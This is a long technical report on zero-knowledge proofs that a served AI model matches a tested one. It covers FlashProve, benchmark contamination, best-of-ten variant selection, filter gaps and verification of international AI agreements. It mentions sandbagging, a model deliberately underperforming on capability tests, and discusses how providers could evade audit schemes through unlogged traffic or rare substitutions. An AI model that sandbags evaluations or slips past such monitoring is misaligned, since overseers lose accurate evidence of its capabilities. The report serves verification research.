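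Formal methods can also cover the code itself. Succinct's *SP1 Lean* takes the constraints that SP1 actually enforces and proves that any values satisfying them give the right result for each processor instruction. This addresses the problem of missing checks. A similar proof for a neural network would have to cover matrix products, lookups and rounding, but these operations recur in every layer.

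*A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Tolmach and Conejero, 2026) describes tools that translate cryptographic code from the programming language Rust into Lean, where AI systems search for proofs that the code meets a formal specification. The Lean kernel checks every proof, so a mistake by the AI can't make a false theorem pass. Song's verifier is already in Rust, but FlashProve's fast verifier is in C++, so its developers would need a different translator or a new verifier in Rust.

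### Leaks outside the proof

The definition of zero knowledge covers the contents of a proof, but a customer can also observe how long the proof took to generate. The current version of FlashProve has no protection against the timing leak that Anthropic warned about. A single measurement would be noisy, but an attacker could send the same prompt hundreds of times and average the times. Benchmark attestations are much safer from this leak than a live service, because the developer can publish all the proofs together without revealing the time for each question.

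A missing proof can also leak information about which model is running. Suppose one model fails to produce a proof for 0.1% of replies and another for 0.3%. After 5,000 requests, an observer would expect 5 missing proofs from the first and 15 from the second. An observer who guesses the second model whenever at least 10 are missing, and the first otherwise, would be right more than 90% of the time. Song's target of one failure in about a million replies would make such comparisons much slower but still possible.

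FlashProve also protects the weights for only a limited number of batches per commitment, which *Sable* gives as 688,127. At 24 requests per batch, that is 16.5 million requests, which matches Anthropic's figure of roughly 16 million. A provider that proved requests one at a time would need a new commitment after 688,127 requests. The provider would also have to count batches across all its machines, because proofs beyond the limit could still be valid while revealing information about the weights.

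Most systems reveal the architecture, and other public data can reveal more than the layer sizes. *zkLLMPoT*, for example, makes public the scale factors used for rounding. If a developer sets each scale so that the largest weight in a matrix just fits into 16 bits, anyone can calculate that weight's magnitude from the scale. Rounding the scales to powers of two would reveal only a rough range for that magnitude.

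## What a valid proof leaves unverified

Suppose a developer publishes a proof that its committed model scored 75% on a benchmark of 1,000 questions, and neither the mathematics nor the code has a flaw. The score is then beyond reasonable dispute, but most readers want the score as evidence of something else. A hospital wants to know whether the product it is buying will answer its doctors' questions correctly, and a government may want to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon. Answering either question from the score requires further assumptions that the proof does not support.

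### Which model the proof covers

A proof covers one set of weights, but a developer may run dozens of models: a small one for free users, a large one for paying customers, trial versions that a few percent of customers get without knowing it, and unreleased models that only staff can use. The claim being proved doesn't include a product name, so all of these models could share the name on the benchmark result. The guarantee applies only to the committed weights, not to any reference model outside the proof, as Gong, Liu and Li (2026) note in *Hollow-LLM Attack*. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) describe the same gap for leaderboards in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, where they found no guarantee that the version on LMArena's public leaderboard was the one behind the developer's API.

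The evidence needed to close this gap depends on who can see the model's replies. Customers can challenge randomly chosen replies. If the provider sends easy questions to a smaller model, it can publish a commitment for each model, and the proofs will show which model answered. A company that hosts an open model can also publish the salt it used in the commitment, so that anyone can recompute the commitment from the public weight file and confirm that the host serves that model.

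These checks don't work for unreleased models, because outsiders receive no replies they could challenge. A developer could publish an excellent safety score for its public model while its staff use a more capable one that nobody has tested. Discovering this would take inspectors who can see what runs on the developer's computers, or employees who are free to talk.

### Size and effort

Gong and colleagues establish that a valid proof also does not show how much computation the model effectively uses. The output still follows correctly from the committed weights and the public architecture, so this is not a flaw in the proof system. The limitation matters to a customer who pays more for a 400-billion-parameter model, assuming that a larger model must be doing more work.

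Gong and colleagues consider two partial remedies. The provider can run the model on trusted hardware, which gives outsiders better evidence of what the machine did, or auditors can add demanding behavioural tests. Neither gives a general guarantee. The simplest protection is to stop treating the parameter count as a measure of quality. A customer who pays for a proven score on difficult questions, and checks that later answers come from the same model, has less reason to care about its size.

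### Questions the model has already seen

A valid proof does not show whether the model was trained on the benchmark's questions. Suppose a model has memorized the answers to 200 of the 1,000 questions and gets 70% of the others right. It answers 200 + 560 = 760 questions correctly and scores 76%, although its accuracy on new questions is 70%. The verifier still accepts the proof because every answer came from the committed weights.

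*Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice* traces this gap to the definition of soundness. A proof of accuracy is sound only for a fixed statement about one commitment and one set of questions, but auditors want to know how accurate the model would be on new questions. They can infer this from the proof only if the test questions are independent of the model and its training data, which they aren't if the developer knew even some of them before committing to the weights. The paper concludes that an audit is unlikely to be secure if it uses a public test set or reuses one that the developer has largely seen.

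In the paper's experiments, a model could pass an audit with over 99% accuracy and get less than 30% on new examples of the same kind. Most of the evidence comes from decision trees, with only preliminary results for neural networks, so the figures are weak evidence of how far a language model's score could be inflated. The weakness in the reasoning is the same for decision trees and neural networks. The researchers also reviewed nine published certification schemes and found six at least partly vulnerable, in several cases because the designers had not specified when the developer sees the questions.

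The paper's safer protocol, called *commit-sample-prove*, has the developer commit first. The auditor then draws new questions at random from the population it cares about, and the developer proves its score on them. What the paper adds to the familiar rule of committing first is an exact statement of what a pass means. Suppose the auditor wants a model with at least 75% accuracy and draws 10,000 questions. It allows a margin of 2 points for bad luck, so the model passes with a measured score of 73% or more. By Hoeffding's inequality, the chance that the measured score is off by 2 points or more is at most

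> 2 · exp(−2 · 10,000 · 0.02²) = 2 · exp(−8) = 0.0007

A model with a true accuracy of 75% therefore almost always passes, and one below 71% almost never does. Models in between may pass or fail. The certificate guarantees 71%, not the 75% the auditor asked for, and narrowing this gap to 2 points would take 40,000 questions. If the auditor can accept an error probability of 5%, about 4,600 questions are enough for the 4-point margin.

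This protocol works with any commitment scheme and proof system that have the standard properties, so a developer would not need new cryptography. Proving 10,000 short answers with FlashProve would cost about $65, and writing the questions would likely cost far more. Because each audit uses up its questions, the researchers suggest that auditors could also draw tests continuously from real customers' requests.

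MMLU and most other well-known benchmarks cannot meet the protocol's conditions, because their questions have been online for years. An evaluator can instead write new questions of similar difficulty and compare the scores. If the model above got 76% on the 1,000 old questions and 70% on 1,000 new ones, the difference would be about three times its standard error, which is strong evidence of a problem. But the evaluator has to show that the new questions are no harder than the old ones.

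### How the developer trained the weights

Inspecting the training data would answer the question more directly. It would also show things that no test score can, such as whether the developer used stolen documents. A proof of inference starts from finished weights, so it does not show where they came from.

Proofs of training could supply this evidence. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) distinguishes proofs that a developer carried out every training step correctly from proofs of a single property of the training, such as *differential privacy*, which limits how much any one person's record can affect the weights. A proof of differential privacy shows that the developer limited each example's influence and added the promised random noise at each step.

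Proving a whole training run is far harder than proving an inference. Training is long and often random, and each step depends on the one before, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains. *zkLLMPoT*, which avoids the problem by testing only the finished model, reports that Kaizen, a 2024 system for proving training, takes about 15 minutes per step for VGG-11, an image classifier. At that speed, 10,000 steps would take 104 days to prove. Proofs of differentially private training can take on the order of 100 hours on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small images.

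Fine-tuning is easier to prove if the developer trains only an adapter, a small set of weights added to the model. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) reports 17 seconds of proving per step for a small adapter and 31 seconds for one twice as large, on sequences of 2,048 tokens. Proving 10,000 steps one after another would take roughly two to four days. The system then merges the proofs into one of about 4 megabytes, which a laptop can check in less than a fifth of a second. As with ZkAudit, however, the proof would not reveal any test questions in the base model's training data.

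Even a proof of the complete run shows only that the stated procedure turned the committed data into the committed weights, and the developer chose that data. According to *Certified in Theory, Broken in Practice*, if the developer already knew the audit questions, the audit can't be repaired by adding a proof of training to the proof of accuracy, or by simple statistical comparisons of the training data with the audit data. A ZkAudit-style search of the committed data for the benchmark's questions would help, but a search for exact copies would miss paraphrases and translations. For differential privacy, where there are no audit questions to keep secret, the same paper suggests that each person sign their own record and the developer prove that every record has a different signer. It leaves the design of an efficient version to future work.

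*ZKPROV* (2025) uses signed metadata to tie a model to an approved dataset, for instance in a hospital, without proving the training steps. This could help show that a model is based on approved records. But to rule out contamination, an auditor needs a much stronger claim, that nothing else went into the training.

#### Cheaper records of training

Researchers have also looked for ways to verify training without zero-knowledge proofs. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) calls repeating the training unworkable because it would take as much computing as the original run and require the developer to hand over its data and weights. In an earlier proposal, "proof of learning", the developer saved copies of the weights at intervals so that a checker could repeat selected segments. Other researchers later found ways to fake these records.

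In *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023) define a "Proof-of-Training-Data" as a protocol that convinces a verifier which data produced a set of weights. One of their methods relies on a model temporarily fitting data unusually well just after training on it, which lets a verifier use saved copies of the weights to estimate when the model saw each example. Liu and Sharma (2026) object in *Training Witnesses* that evidence of the declared data does not rule out additional, undeclared data. This objection is serious for benchmark results, because a developer that trained on test questions would be unlikely to declare them.

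Liu and Sharma's own system records every step as it happens. Each record contains a hash of the data, a fingerprint of the weights before and after the step, and a link to the previous record. The fingerprint is a small projection of the weights, chosen so that changing only a few weights always changes it. For a model with two weights, (3, 5), a simplified fingerprint could be their sum, 8. Changing one weight changes the sum, so a cheater who wants to keep it at 8 has to change both, for example to (4, 4). In a large model, a change that keeps the fingerprint the same must affect many weights, which makes it easier to detect when a checker replays the step.

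The checker replays only a random sample of steps. If it replays 1% of them, it misses a run with 300 false steps about 5% of the time and a run with two false steps 98% of the time. A short benchmark might fit into a few steps, so an auditor looking for contamination should replay a much larger share.

Recording has low overhead, adding at most 19% to training time and at most 11% to memory use for a model with 2 billion parameters. But the fast version relies on a deliberately scrambled program on the trainer's machine, and Liu and Sharma assume that the trainer can't alter the program or forge its behaviour. The checker also needs the model's starting state and final weights, so the developer of a closed model would have to show the weights to an auditor.

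| Evidence about training | Reported cost | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Proof of every step (Kaizen) | 15 minutes per step, small image classifier | whether the committed data contain paraphrased test questions |
| Proof of adapter training (*Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs*) | 17–31 seconds per step | everything the base model learned earlier |
| Records with random replays (Liu and Sharma) | up to 19% more training time, 2 billion parameters | a few false steps, and the honesty of the recording program |

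None of these methods can reconstruct a trustworthy training history for an existing large language model. Testing the model on new questions is currently the only practical check for contamination.

### The best of ten variants

A developer can also get an inflated score without training on any of the questions. Suppose it has ten variants of a model, all with a true accuracy of 70%, and tests each on 200 questions. Chance alone makes the scores differ. The standard error of one score is

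> √(0.7 · 0.3 / 200) = 0.032, or 3.2 points

The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is, on average, 1.54 standard errors above the mean. The best variant scores about 1.54 · 3.2 ≈ 5 points too high, so the developer can publish a valid proof of a 75% score. A single variant would reach 75% about 7% of the time, and the best of ten would reach it about half the time.

The table gives the average gain for other numbers of variants and questions, again with a true accuracy of 70%:

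| Variants tested | 200 questions | 1,000 questions | 10,000 questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8 points | 0.8 points | 0.3 points |
| 10 | 5.0 points | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 27 | 6.5 points | 2.9 points | 0.9 points |
| 100 | 8.1 points | 3.6 points | 1.1 points |

These figures assume that the variants make independent mistakes. Variants of one model usually fail on many of the same questions, so luck creates smaller differences between their scores. If two models each had 70% accuracy and made independent mistakes, exactly one of them would be right on 42% of the questions. If that share is only 10.5% for the variants, the average gain from picking the best of ten on 200 questions falls by half, to 2.5 points. The variants also differ somewhat in real ability, so part of the winner's lead may be genuine.

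Singh and colleagues documented this kind of selection on LMArena's leaderboard, Chatbot Arena, where a few companies could test several variants in private and publish only the score they preferred. By their count, Meta tested 27 private variants between January and March 2025, just before it released Llama 4, and Google tested 10. They found none from academic laboratories. Meta had another 16 on the separate leaderboard for models that process images.

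To measure the effect, Singh and colleagues submitted the same model twice under different names. One copy scored 1,069 and the other 1,052, with four other models between them. The margins of error, about 20 points each, overlap, so chance alone could produce this difference and move a model several places. Two different variants of a larger model scored 1,097 and 1,059, with nine models between them. These are single comparisons and can't establish an average gain. Several of the researchers disclose that they work at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard, but the statistical argument doesn't depend on their affiliation.

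A proof attached to each entry would not have prevented the selection, because each published score would have been correct. To interpret a score, readers need to know how many tests the developer ran. Singh and colleagues recommend that the leaderboard publish every score permanently and limit each company to a fixed number of private variants, such as three at a time. Commitments would help enforce both rules. The organisers could require a commitment before each test begins and list it with the result, however poor. They would have to count tests rather than commitments, because a new salt gives the same weights a new commitment.

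An auditor who knows how many tests were run can correct for that number. To cover ten models at once, the auditor divides the permitted 5% chance of error by ten, which widens the margin for 400 questions from ±6.8 to ±8.7 points.

The count is reliable only if an outsider controls the test. With a public benchmark, the developer can test a hundred variants on its own machines and make a proof only for the best one. To prevent this, the developer can be required to choose a variant first, which is then scored once on new questions. New questions are not enough if the developer is allowed to repeat the audit. A model with a true accuracy of 72% would pass the 10,000-question audit described above, with its threshold of 73%, about 1.3% of the time. A developer that put ten such models through separate audits would have a 12% chance of getting at least one pass that it could publish.

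### Ability that the test did not bring out

Developers want a low score on a test of dangerous capabilities, such as finding security holes in software. If they test ten variants on 200 questions and select the one with the lowest score, that score will understate the variant's capability by about 5 points. But a low score has a larger problem, even when the developer honestly tests a single model.

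A score shows what the model did with one prompt, one set of tools and one limit on its reasoning. *Elicitation* is the work of finding the conditions under which a model performs best. Suppose a model solves 12% of a set of hacking tasks, and the developer proves it. The same result could have come about in several ways:

- The model may have tried every task once and succeeded 12% of the time. If it has the same chance on each task and its attempts are independent, someone who lets it try ten times will see at least one success on 1 − 0.88¹⁰ = 72% of the tasks.
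- It may have refused 80% of the tasks and solved 60% of the rest. A differently worded request, or a little fine-tuning, might remove the refusals.
- It may have lacked a tool that a real attacker would provide, such as a program for running code.
- It may have recognised the test and done badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*.

A valid proof of a benchmark result shows that the model can do at least as well as its score. It can't rule out better performance, even when the score is low, because someone might later find a prompt, tool or training method that raises the score.

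No proof of inference can cover every way of eliciting a capability, so the best available evidence that a model lacks one is a serious attempt to elicit it that failed. Evaluators with a strong incentive to succeed should vary the prompts, supply good tools, allow many attempts and fine-tune the model on similar tasks. Proofs can document part of this work by tying the transcript of each run to the committed weights, so an outsider can count the attempts and see what the model had to work with. Fine-tuning changes the weights and therefore the commitment, but a proof of adapter training could show that the modified model started from the committed one. At 17 to 31 seconds per step, 500 steps of such training would take about 2.4 to 4.3 hours to prove. This may be one of the more practical uses for proofs of training, since an elicitation test needs only a short run from a known starting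 point.

### Filters around the model

Customers rarely use a model on its own. A provider may run a classifier that blocks dangerous requests before they reach the model, and another that withholds dangerous replies. The usual proof covers only one network, so it leaves these filters unverified.

Suppose the bare model correctly answers 40% of a set of questions about dangerous chemistry, and a filter blocks 95% of those questions regardless of difficulty. The complete service then answers only 2% correctly. Both figures are accurate, but the 2% describes the risk from an ordinary customer who doesn't try to get around the filter, while the 40% is closer to the risk from a thief who steals the weights or an employee with direct access. A developer could give a false impression of safety by publishing only a proof of the 2% figure, and would hide the benefit of its filter by publishing only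 a proof of the 40%.

The developer can close this gap by committing to the filters as well. For a normal reply, it would prove that the first filter admitted the request, that the model produced the reply and that the second filter released it. For a blocked request, the developer would prove that a filter rejected it. If the filters are much smaller than the model, these proofs should add little computation. The developer can keep the filters' weights secret, which makes it harder for attackers to search for weaknesses. However, providers may update their filters whenever they discover a new way around them. Each update would require a new commitment, and proven test results for the old filter would provide little evidence about the new one.

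For dangerous capabilities, a developer should report the score with and without the filters. Otherwise, a reader can't tell whether the model lacks the ability or the service restricts access to it.

### Whether the benchmark measures what it claims

Even a fresh test of the right model, with no selection, can measure the wrong thing. South and colleagues acknowledge that an attestation is "only as useful as the evaluation itself". They mention bias tests that examine race and gender separately but miss problems affecting a combination of the two, and models that people use for purposes the benchmark doesn't cover.

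A valid proof does not show, for example, that the benchmark's answer key is correct. If 3% of the reference answers are wrong, a model that answers every question correctly scores 97%, and a model that memorised the key scores 100%. Valid proofs would confirm both scores, even though the scores put the models in the wrong order.

Singh and colleagues fine-tuned models on mixtures with different shares of data from Chatbot Arena, a preference leaderboard, and compared them on ArenaHard, a set of prompts that resembles the arena's. Increasing the share from 0% to 70% raised the win rate from 23.5% to 49.9% but brought little benefit on other tasks. Commit-sample-prove would not detect that the gain was narrow, because the models really had become better at new prompts of the same kind. An auditor would have to test them on other kinds of tasks to notice.

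*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) infers that such leaderboards measure how persuasive typical users find a reply, rather than how well a model performs in long and consequential work. The claim about long work is convincing, since a vote on a short exchange gives little information about a task that takes days. The claim about persuasiveness goes beyond the leaderboard data, which show that developers can fit a model to the arena's prompts and voters, but not whether voters reward persuasive writing, correct answers or a pleasant tone.

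A valid proof of a benchmark score does not show that the score predicts results outside the test, which takes separate evidence. A hospital could have doctors grade several models' answers to a few hundred real questions and check whether the models with higher benchmark scores also get better grades. A developer could then prove its model's score on the hospital's questions, but only people can judge whether those questions and grades reflect good medical advice.

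### What the proof still settles

Given these gaps, the proof may not be worth computing. It rules out the possibility that the developer made the number up, but the best-documented leaderboard disputes were not about that. In the Llama 4 case, the complaint was that users got a different version, and Singh and colleagues complained about selection. People may also read too much into a proof. Gong and colleagues found two cryptocurrency companies whose published explanations of such proofs suggest that the proofs confirm a model's size. A "verified" label beside a score could mislead more people than an ordinary claim in a press release, which readers already know to distrust.

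The argument in favour is that a valid proof narrows later disagreements. Suppose the developer has proved a score of 75% on 1,000 questions, and an independent evaluator then gets 60% from the public service on 1,000 new ones. Without a commitment, the developer can answer that the evaluator reached an older version or made a mistake, and nobody can check. With a commitment, the evaluator can publish its transcripts and demand proofs that a random sample of the replies came from the committed model. If the developer serves the integer version and still can't produce those proofs, it was serving a different model from the one it tested.

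If the developer can prove both scores, the same weights produced them, so it can't attribute the difference to a different model. Chance can't account for a difference of 15 points, which is about seven times the standard error, and picking the best of 100 equally good variants would explain fewer than 4 points. The rest must come from contamination, harder questions, or different prompts and tools. The evaluator can test each of these by running the old questions under its own conditions and having other people compare the difficulty of the two sets.

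## Uses in testing and regulating AI models

Anthropic has suggested several uses for these proofs, from an evaluator checking a single chatbot to a state checking another state's data centres. Infobae described these uses in its first report on FlashProve and in *Anthropic usará matemáticas para comprobar qué modelo de IA está usando* (2026). The table gives a workable arrangement for each.

| Claim to check | Who proves | Who verifies | What is public | How often | Do present systems suffice? |
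|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The tested model is the one served | developer | evaluator, customers | commitment, test score, root of a log of replies | random replies every day | for short replies from an integer version |
| Only approved models answer users | every provider | regulator | list of approved commitments | random replies, plus inspections | only for traffic the regulator knows about |
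| Nobody has tampered with the inference server | the laboratory's own servers | a separate machine, or the customer | commitment | every high-stakes reply | for short replies, with a delay of minutes |
| A named model reviewed a firm's code | the model's provider | the firm's customers | hash of the code, instructions, review | once per release | for small pieces of code |
| Declared chips serve inference and don't train models | the state that owns the chips | the other state | commitments to recorded traffic | random samples, continuously | no |

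### From a test before release to checks after it

Suppose an independent institute tests a chatbot before its release and wants to know afterwards whether customers are getting the same model. The whole procedure could run like this:

1. The developer gives the institute a commitment *C* to the weights, along with the architecture, the tokenizer, the number format, the rule for choosing tokens and a commitment to the hidden prompt. The institute dates the entry and puts it in a public register.
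2. Only then does the institute send its questions, say 1,000 short ones. The developer returns the answers with a proof for each, and the institute publishes the score next to *C*.
3. At release, the developer names *C* as the model behind the product. Every reply comes with a signed receipt that contains *C*, the time and a hash of the request and the reply.
4. Each hour, the developer puts all the receipts into a Merkle tree and publishes the root. This fixes the list of replies before anyone knows which ones the institute will check.
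5. Each day, a public source releases a random number, which selects 100 receipts from the log. The developer has 24 hours to prove those replies.
6. If a proof fails or doesn't arrive, the institute investigates. If the developer can't explain the failure, the institute withdraws its statement that the product is the model it tested.

The register in step 1 matters because customers need to get the commitment from someone they trust to vouch for the model, as Ticong points out. If the developer handed out commitments itself, it could give the institute one value and its customers another, and all the proofs would still be valid.

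The chance of catching a substitution depends on the number of checks and on the share of false replies, and hardly at all on the size of the service. With 100 checks a day on a service that sends 10 million replies:

| Share of replies from another model | Such replies per day | Caught within a day | Caught within 30 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100,000 | 63% | almost certainly |
| 0.1% | 10,000 | 9.5% | 95% |
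| 0.01% | 1,000 | 1% | 26% |
| 0.001% | 100 | 0.1% | 3% |

The checks would soon catch a provider that substitutes replies to save money, because it has to substitute a large share of them. But they would probably miss a provider that gives an untested model to a single customer.

Even a modest chance of detection can deter a provider that has a lot to lose. MIRI's working paper borrows the term "covert adversary" from cryptography for a party that cheats only if it expects to go undetected. Such a party expects to lose by cheating if the probability of detection times the penalty exceeds the gain. If a substitution would earn $1 million and the penalty is $50 million, any chance of detection above 2% is enough to deter it.

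Deterrence weakens if honest providers also sometimes fail to produce proofs. If honest proofs fail 0.1% of the time, 3,000 checks a month will produce three failures on average, the same number that substituting 0.1% of replies would cause. A cheating provider could then blame the software. MIRI recommends testing the system beforehand to learn what the usual false alarms look like. It also recommends agreeing on a procedure in which the provider discloses more at each stage until both sides know whether a failure was due to error or fraud.

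Proving and checking would take little computation. FlashProve could prove 100 short replies in about 15 minutes on one H100, and the institute could check them in half an hour. But the developer would have to serve FlashProve's integer version of the model and keep conversations within its short context window.

Privacy is another problem. Verifying a FlashProve proof requires the question and the answer, so the institute would read customers' messages. It could avoid this by sending its own requests from ordinary accounts and having only those proved, but the developer must not be able to recognise them. Alternatively, a prover that hides the input, as *NanoZK* optionally does, could show that the hidden text matches the hash in the log.

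### Traffic that is never proved

This assumes that the log is complete. Suppose the provider logs 10 million honest replies a day but omits another 500,000 that come from an untested model. The checks sample only logged replies, so they would all pass, no matter how many were run.

Customers can close part of this gap by checking that their replies were logged. Anyone who gets a reply without a receipt knows that something is wrong, and anyone with a receipt can ask for the Merkle hashes that place it under the published root. If one in 1,000 recipients of the unlogged replies asked for the hashes, 500 people a day would find their reply missing from the log.

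That works only when the recipient has a reason to complain. A developer's own staff, or a customer who asked for the untested model, would not report it. To cover such traffic, the list of replies has to come from a source other than the provider. MIRI proposes network taps, simple devices on a data centre's cables that hash everything passing through. The inspectors receive only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data. The inspectors later pick hashes at random, and the operator has to account for the traffic that produced them.

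A network tap records only the traffic that passes through its cable. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) describes a gateway device that would block other ways of getting results out, such as the timing of packets, analogue signals and data hidden in packet headers. Checks on hashed traffic can't deal with these, so a proof of inference can't either.

### Only approved models

A regulator could publish a list of commitments to approved model weights and require every provider to prove that randomly chosen replies came from weights on the list. Enter.co notes that the regulator wouldn't have to see the weights or the hardware. If the regulator arranges the list as a Merkle tree, the provider can also prove that its weights match an entry without revealing which one.

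Fine-tuning would make the list long. Each fine-tuned version has its own commitment, so a company that adapts a model for 5,000 business customers would need either 5,000 approvals or a rule allowing small adapters as a class.

MIRI's sample agreement requires approval for both public models and those used only by the developer's staff. It also covers scaffolds, the software that gives a model tools and instructions, and bans certain uses, such as covert influence campaigns. MIRI considers the secret use of approved models for banned purposes the hardest violation to detect. A proof of inference does not expose it, because propaganda from an approved model also has a valid proof. The operator could also prove that an agreed classifier had marked the text as permitted, which would keep the text secret but depend on the classifier's accuracy.

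### A tampered server

An attacker who controls an inference server could alter a model's replies, for instance by adding a back door to code that the model writes. The laboratory has the weights, so it could check a sample of replies by rerunning the requests on a clean machine, using about 1/72 of the GPU time that FlashProve needs. But that machine needs its own copy of the weights, which could also be stolen, and the laboratory has to be sure that the attacker hasn't gained access to the machine.

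With proofs, the laboratory has to protect only the verifier, which needs neither the model's weights nor a graphics card. The prover can run on the compromised servers because an attacker there can't produce a valid proof for an altered reply. The verifier should receive the customer's request before it reaches the servers. Otherwise, the attacker could add an instruction to the prompt and prove the reply to the altered prompt.

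The proof arrives at least a minute after the reply, so the laboratory would have to hold the reply back or risk discovering tampering only after using it. Holding it back is reasonable for code about to go into a bank's systems. A back door may take only a few tokens, so the proof must also be exact for every token, which rules out FlashProve's tolerant policy and Song's default thresholds.

*AViD Workshop 2026* mentions insiders and tampering among developers' own reasons to adopt verifiable inference. It describes proving which version of a model is running as feasible with current methods and commercially useful.

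### A named model reviewed the code

A software firm could show its customers that an advanced cybersecurity model had checked its library for vulnerabilities, as UA.News reports. The model's provider makes a proof of inference, and the firm publishes it with the instructions, the review and a hash of the code. Customers can check that the hash matches the code they installed. To verify a FlashProve proof they also need to see the code, so this suits open-source libraries best.

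FlashProve's window limits the review to small pieces. At roughly 10 tokens per line, a library of 50,000 lines has 500,000 tokens. If each request holds 700 tokens of code and leaves the rest for instructions and the reply, the review takes about 710 requests. Proving them would take 1.8 hours, cost less than $5 and produce 13 gigabytes of proofs. But each request would cover only 70 lines, so the review would miss any flaw that arises from how distant parts of the program interact.

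The firm can also repeat the review until it likes the result. Suppose the model notices a certain flaw 80% of the time. If the firm requests ten reviews, slightly changing the wording or the comments in the code each time, and the results are independent, it has an 89% chance of getting at least one that misses the flaw, which it can then publish. Deterministic decoding doesn't prevent this, since any change to the input can change the reply. The provider should use the same instructions for all customers and publish the number of reviews each firm requested.

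### Inference or training

According to Infobae, the proofs could also help regulators confirm that a company uses a promised share of its computing capacity for inference instead of secretly training new models. This check could support an agreement between states to limit training. It is much harder than the other checks because inspectors need to know what the chips did throughout the period, and a proof covers only one reply.

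Inspectors could count the replies in the log, calculate how much computing they took and compare this with the capacity of the chips. Suppose 10,000 H100s are on the list, the replies account for 80% of their capacity, and the operator says the rest went to idle time and maintenance. If 2,000 of the chips were instead training a model at a typical 40% of their maximum speed, they would perform 10²⁵ operations in about five months. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations.

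The count could also be wrong in the other direction. A proof doesn't show which machine generated a reply, so a state could generate the logged replies on hidden chips while using its declared chips for training. Developers also train models on model-written text, so a data centre that does only inference could be producing training data.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes checking that declared uses of computing follow the rules from checking that there are no undeclared uses. Zero-knowledge proofs can help with declared uses because they show that outputs and test results came from the stated model. Detecting undeclared uses requires other methods, such as metering power in known data centres and using intelligence work to find hidden ones.

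### Views from research on international agreements

According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, an ideal scheme would show that one party follows the rules while keeping both parties' most important secrets secure. Zero-knowledge proofs fit this description unusually well, but researchers on AI agreements have mostly treated them as a later option. Baker and colleagues do not include them in their six proposed layers of verification, which are security features in chips, network taps, analogue sensors, whistleblower programmes, staff interviews and national intelligence. MIRI's design relies on rerunning random samples in a sealed facility, with zero-knowledge proofs as a "tentative plan B" that would replace the reruns if the proofs mature.

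Cost is no longer a good reason to delay using proofs for inference. MIRI wants verification to cost less than 10% as much as the monitored hardware, and ideally less than 1%. If proving a reply takes 72 times as long as generating it, proving one reply in 7,200 adds 1% to the computing. At that rate, a service with 10 million short replies a day could prove almost 1,400 of them. The better reasons to keep proofs as a fallback for now are that they are limited to short contexts and require an integer version of the model.

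In *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible*, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang propose a way to prove how a model was trained. They report that Baker and colleagues put the overhead of proving training at about 500,000 times and object that the proofs reveal the architecture. Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang attribute both problems to existing designs. In their design, the developer commits to the data, the starting weights and a private description of the training. The developer hashes intermediate values at every step, while network taps hash the traffic between machines. An auditor then picks random steps, and the developer proves that those steps, in the original floating-point arithmetic, produced the hashed values.

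They estimate that this would add 2% to 10% to the cost of a large training run and that a working prototype would take about 36 months. The percentage excludes the work of making the proofs, so it doesn't refute the figure of 500,000. The design also doesn't cover mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning or training across several data centres, all of which matter for today's largest models. It is a research plan with 13 open problems, and inspectors can't rely on it yet.

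#### Whether the tools must come first

Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that the means of verification must exist before negotiations begin, because governments won't accept limits they can't check and special-purpose chips for verification would take six to ten years to develop. Harack, Trager and colleagues claim more cautiously in *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) that the political feasibility of an agreement can depend on whether states can verify it. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) urges an early start on mechanisms whose development steps must be done in order, and expects good tools to help bring about agreements.

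The historical examples that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give support the cautious claim better than their own. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty entered into force in 1970, but inspectors gained environmental sampling only under a 1997 protocol. The Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer dates from 1987 and got its non-compliance procedure in 1992. The Biological Weapons Convention has been in force since 1975 without any verification regime. This shows that states will sign such a treaty, but not that they will comply with it. Negotiators could therefore begin with the methods that Baker and colleagues consider closest to ready, such as whistleblower programmes, and add proofs later. Starting work on the technology early is still sensible, because tools that take years to build won't be ready in a crisis if work begins only then.

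### Adoption and law

Anthropic had publicly promised a prototype of "provable inference" before the AViD workshop in May 2026, and FlashProve fulfils that promise. Anthropic wrote in its announcement, quoted in PYMNTS's *Anthropic Develops Tools to Confirm AI Models' Identities* (2026), that such proofs "could contribute to a toolkit for verifying compliance with AI pacing requirements". Pacing requirements limit how fast developers build or release more capable models. The claim is reasonable for rules about which models a company may serve, but proofs of inference would be a small part of a toolkit for verifying limits on training.

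No laboratory plans to deploy the system, and Anthropic has not announced any integration into its commercial Claude services, so evaluators can't yet run the procedure above on any commercial chatbot, even for short replies.

The law gives developers little reason to use proofs of inference. The EU's AI Act and a US executive order revoked in 2025 set thresholds for training computation, and Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues point out that both relied on developers' own reports. A proof of inference couldn't replace those reports because it doesn't show how much computing went into training. Infobae and Enter.co describe regulators as possible users of FlashProve, but neither names a law or technical standard that accepts its proofs.

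A developer could still offer a proof as supporting evidence. A law that relied on such proofs would have to specify who vouches for the commitment, which verifier is accepted, how many replies the provider must prove, and what happens when a proof is missing. It would also have to choose between exact proofs of an integer version of the model and proofs of the served version that tolerate small numerical differences.
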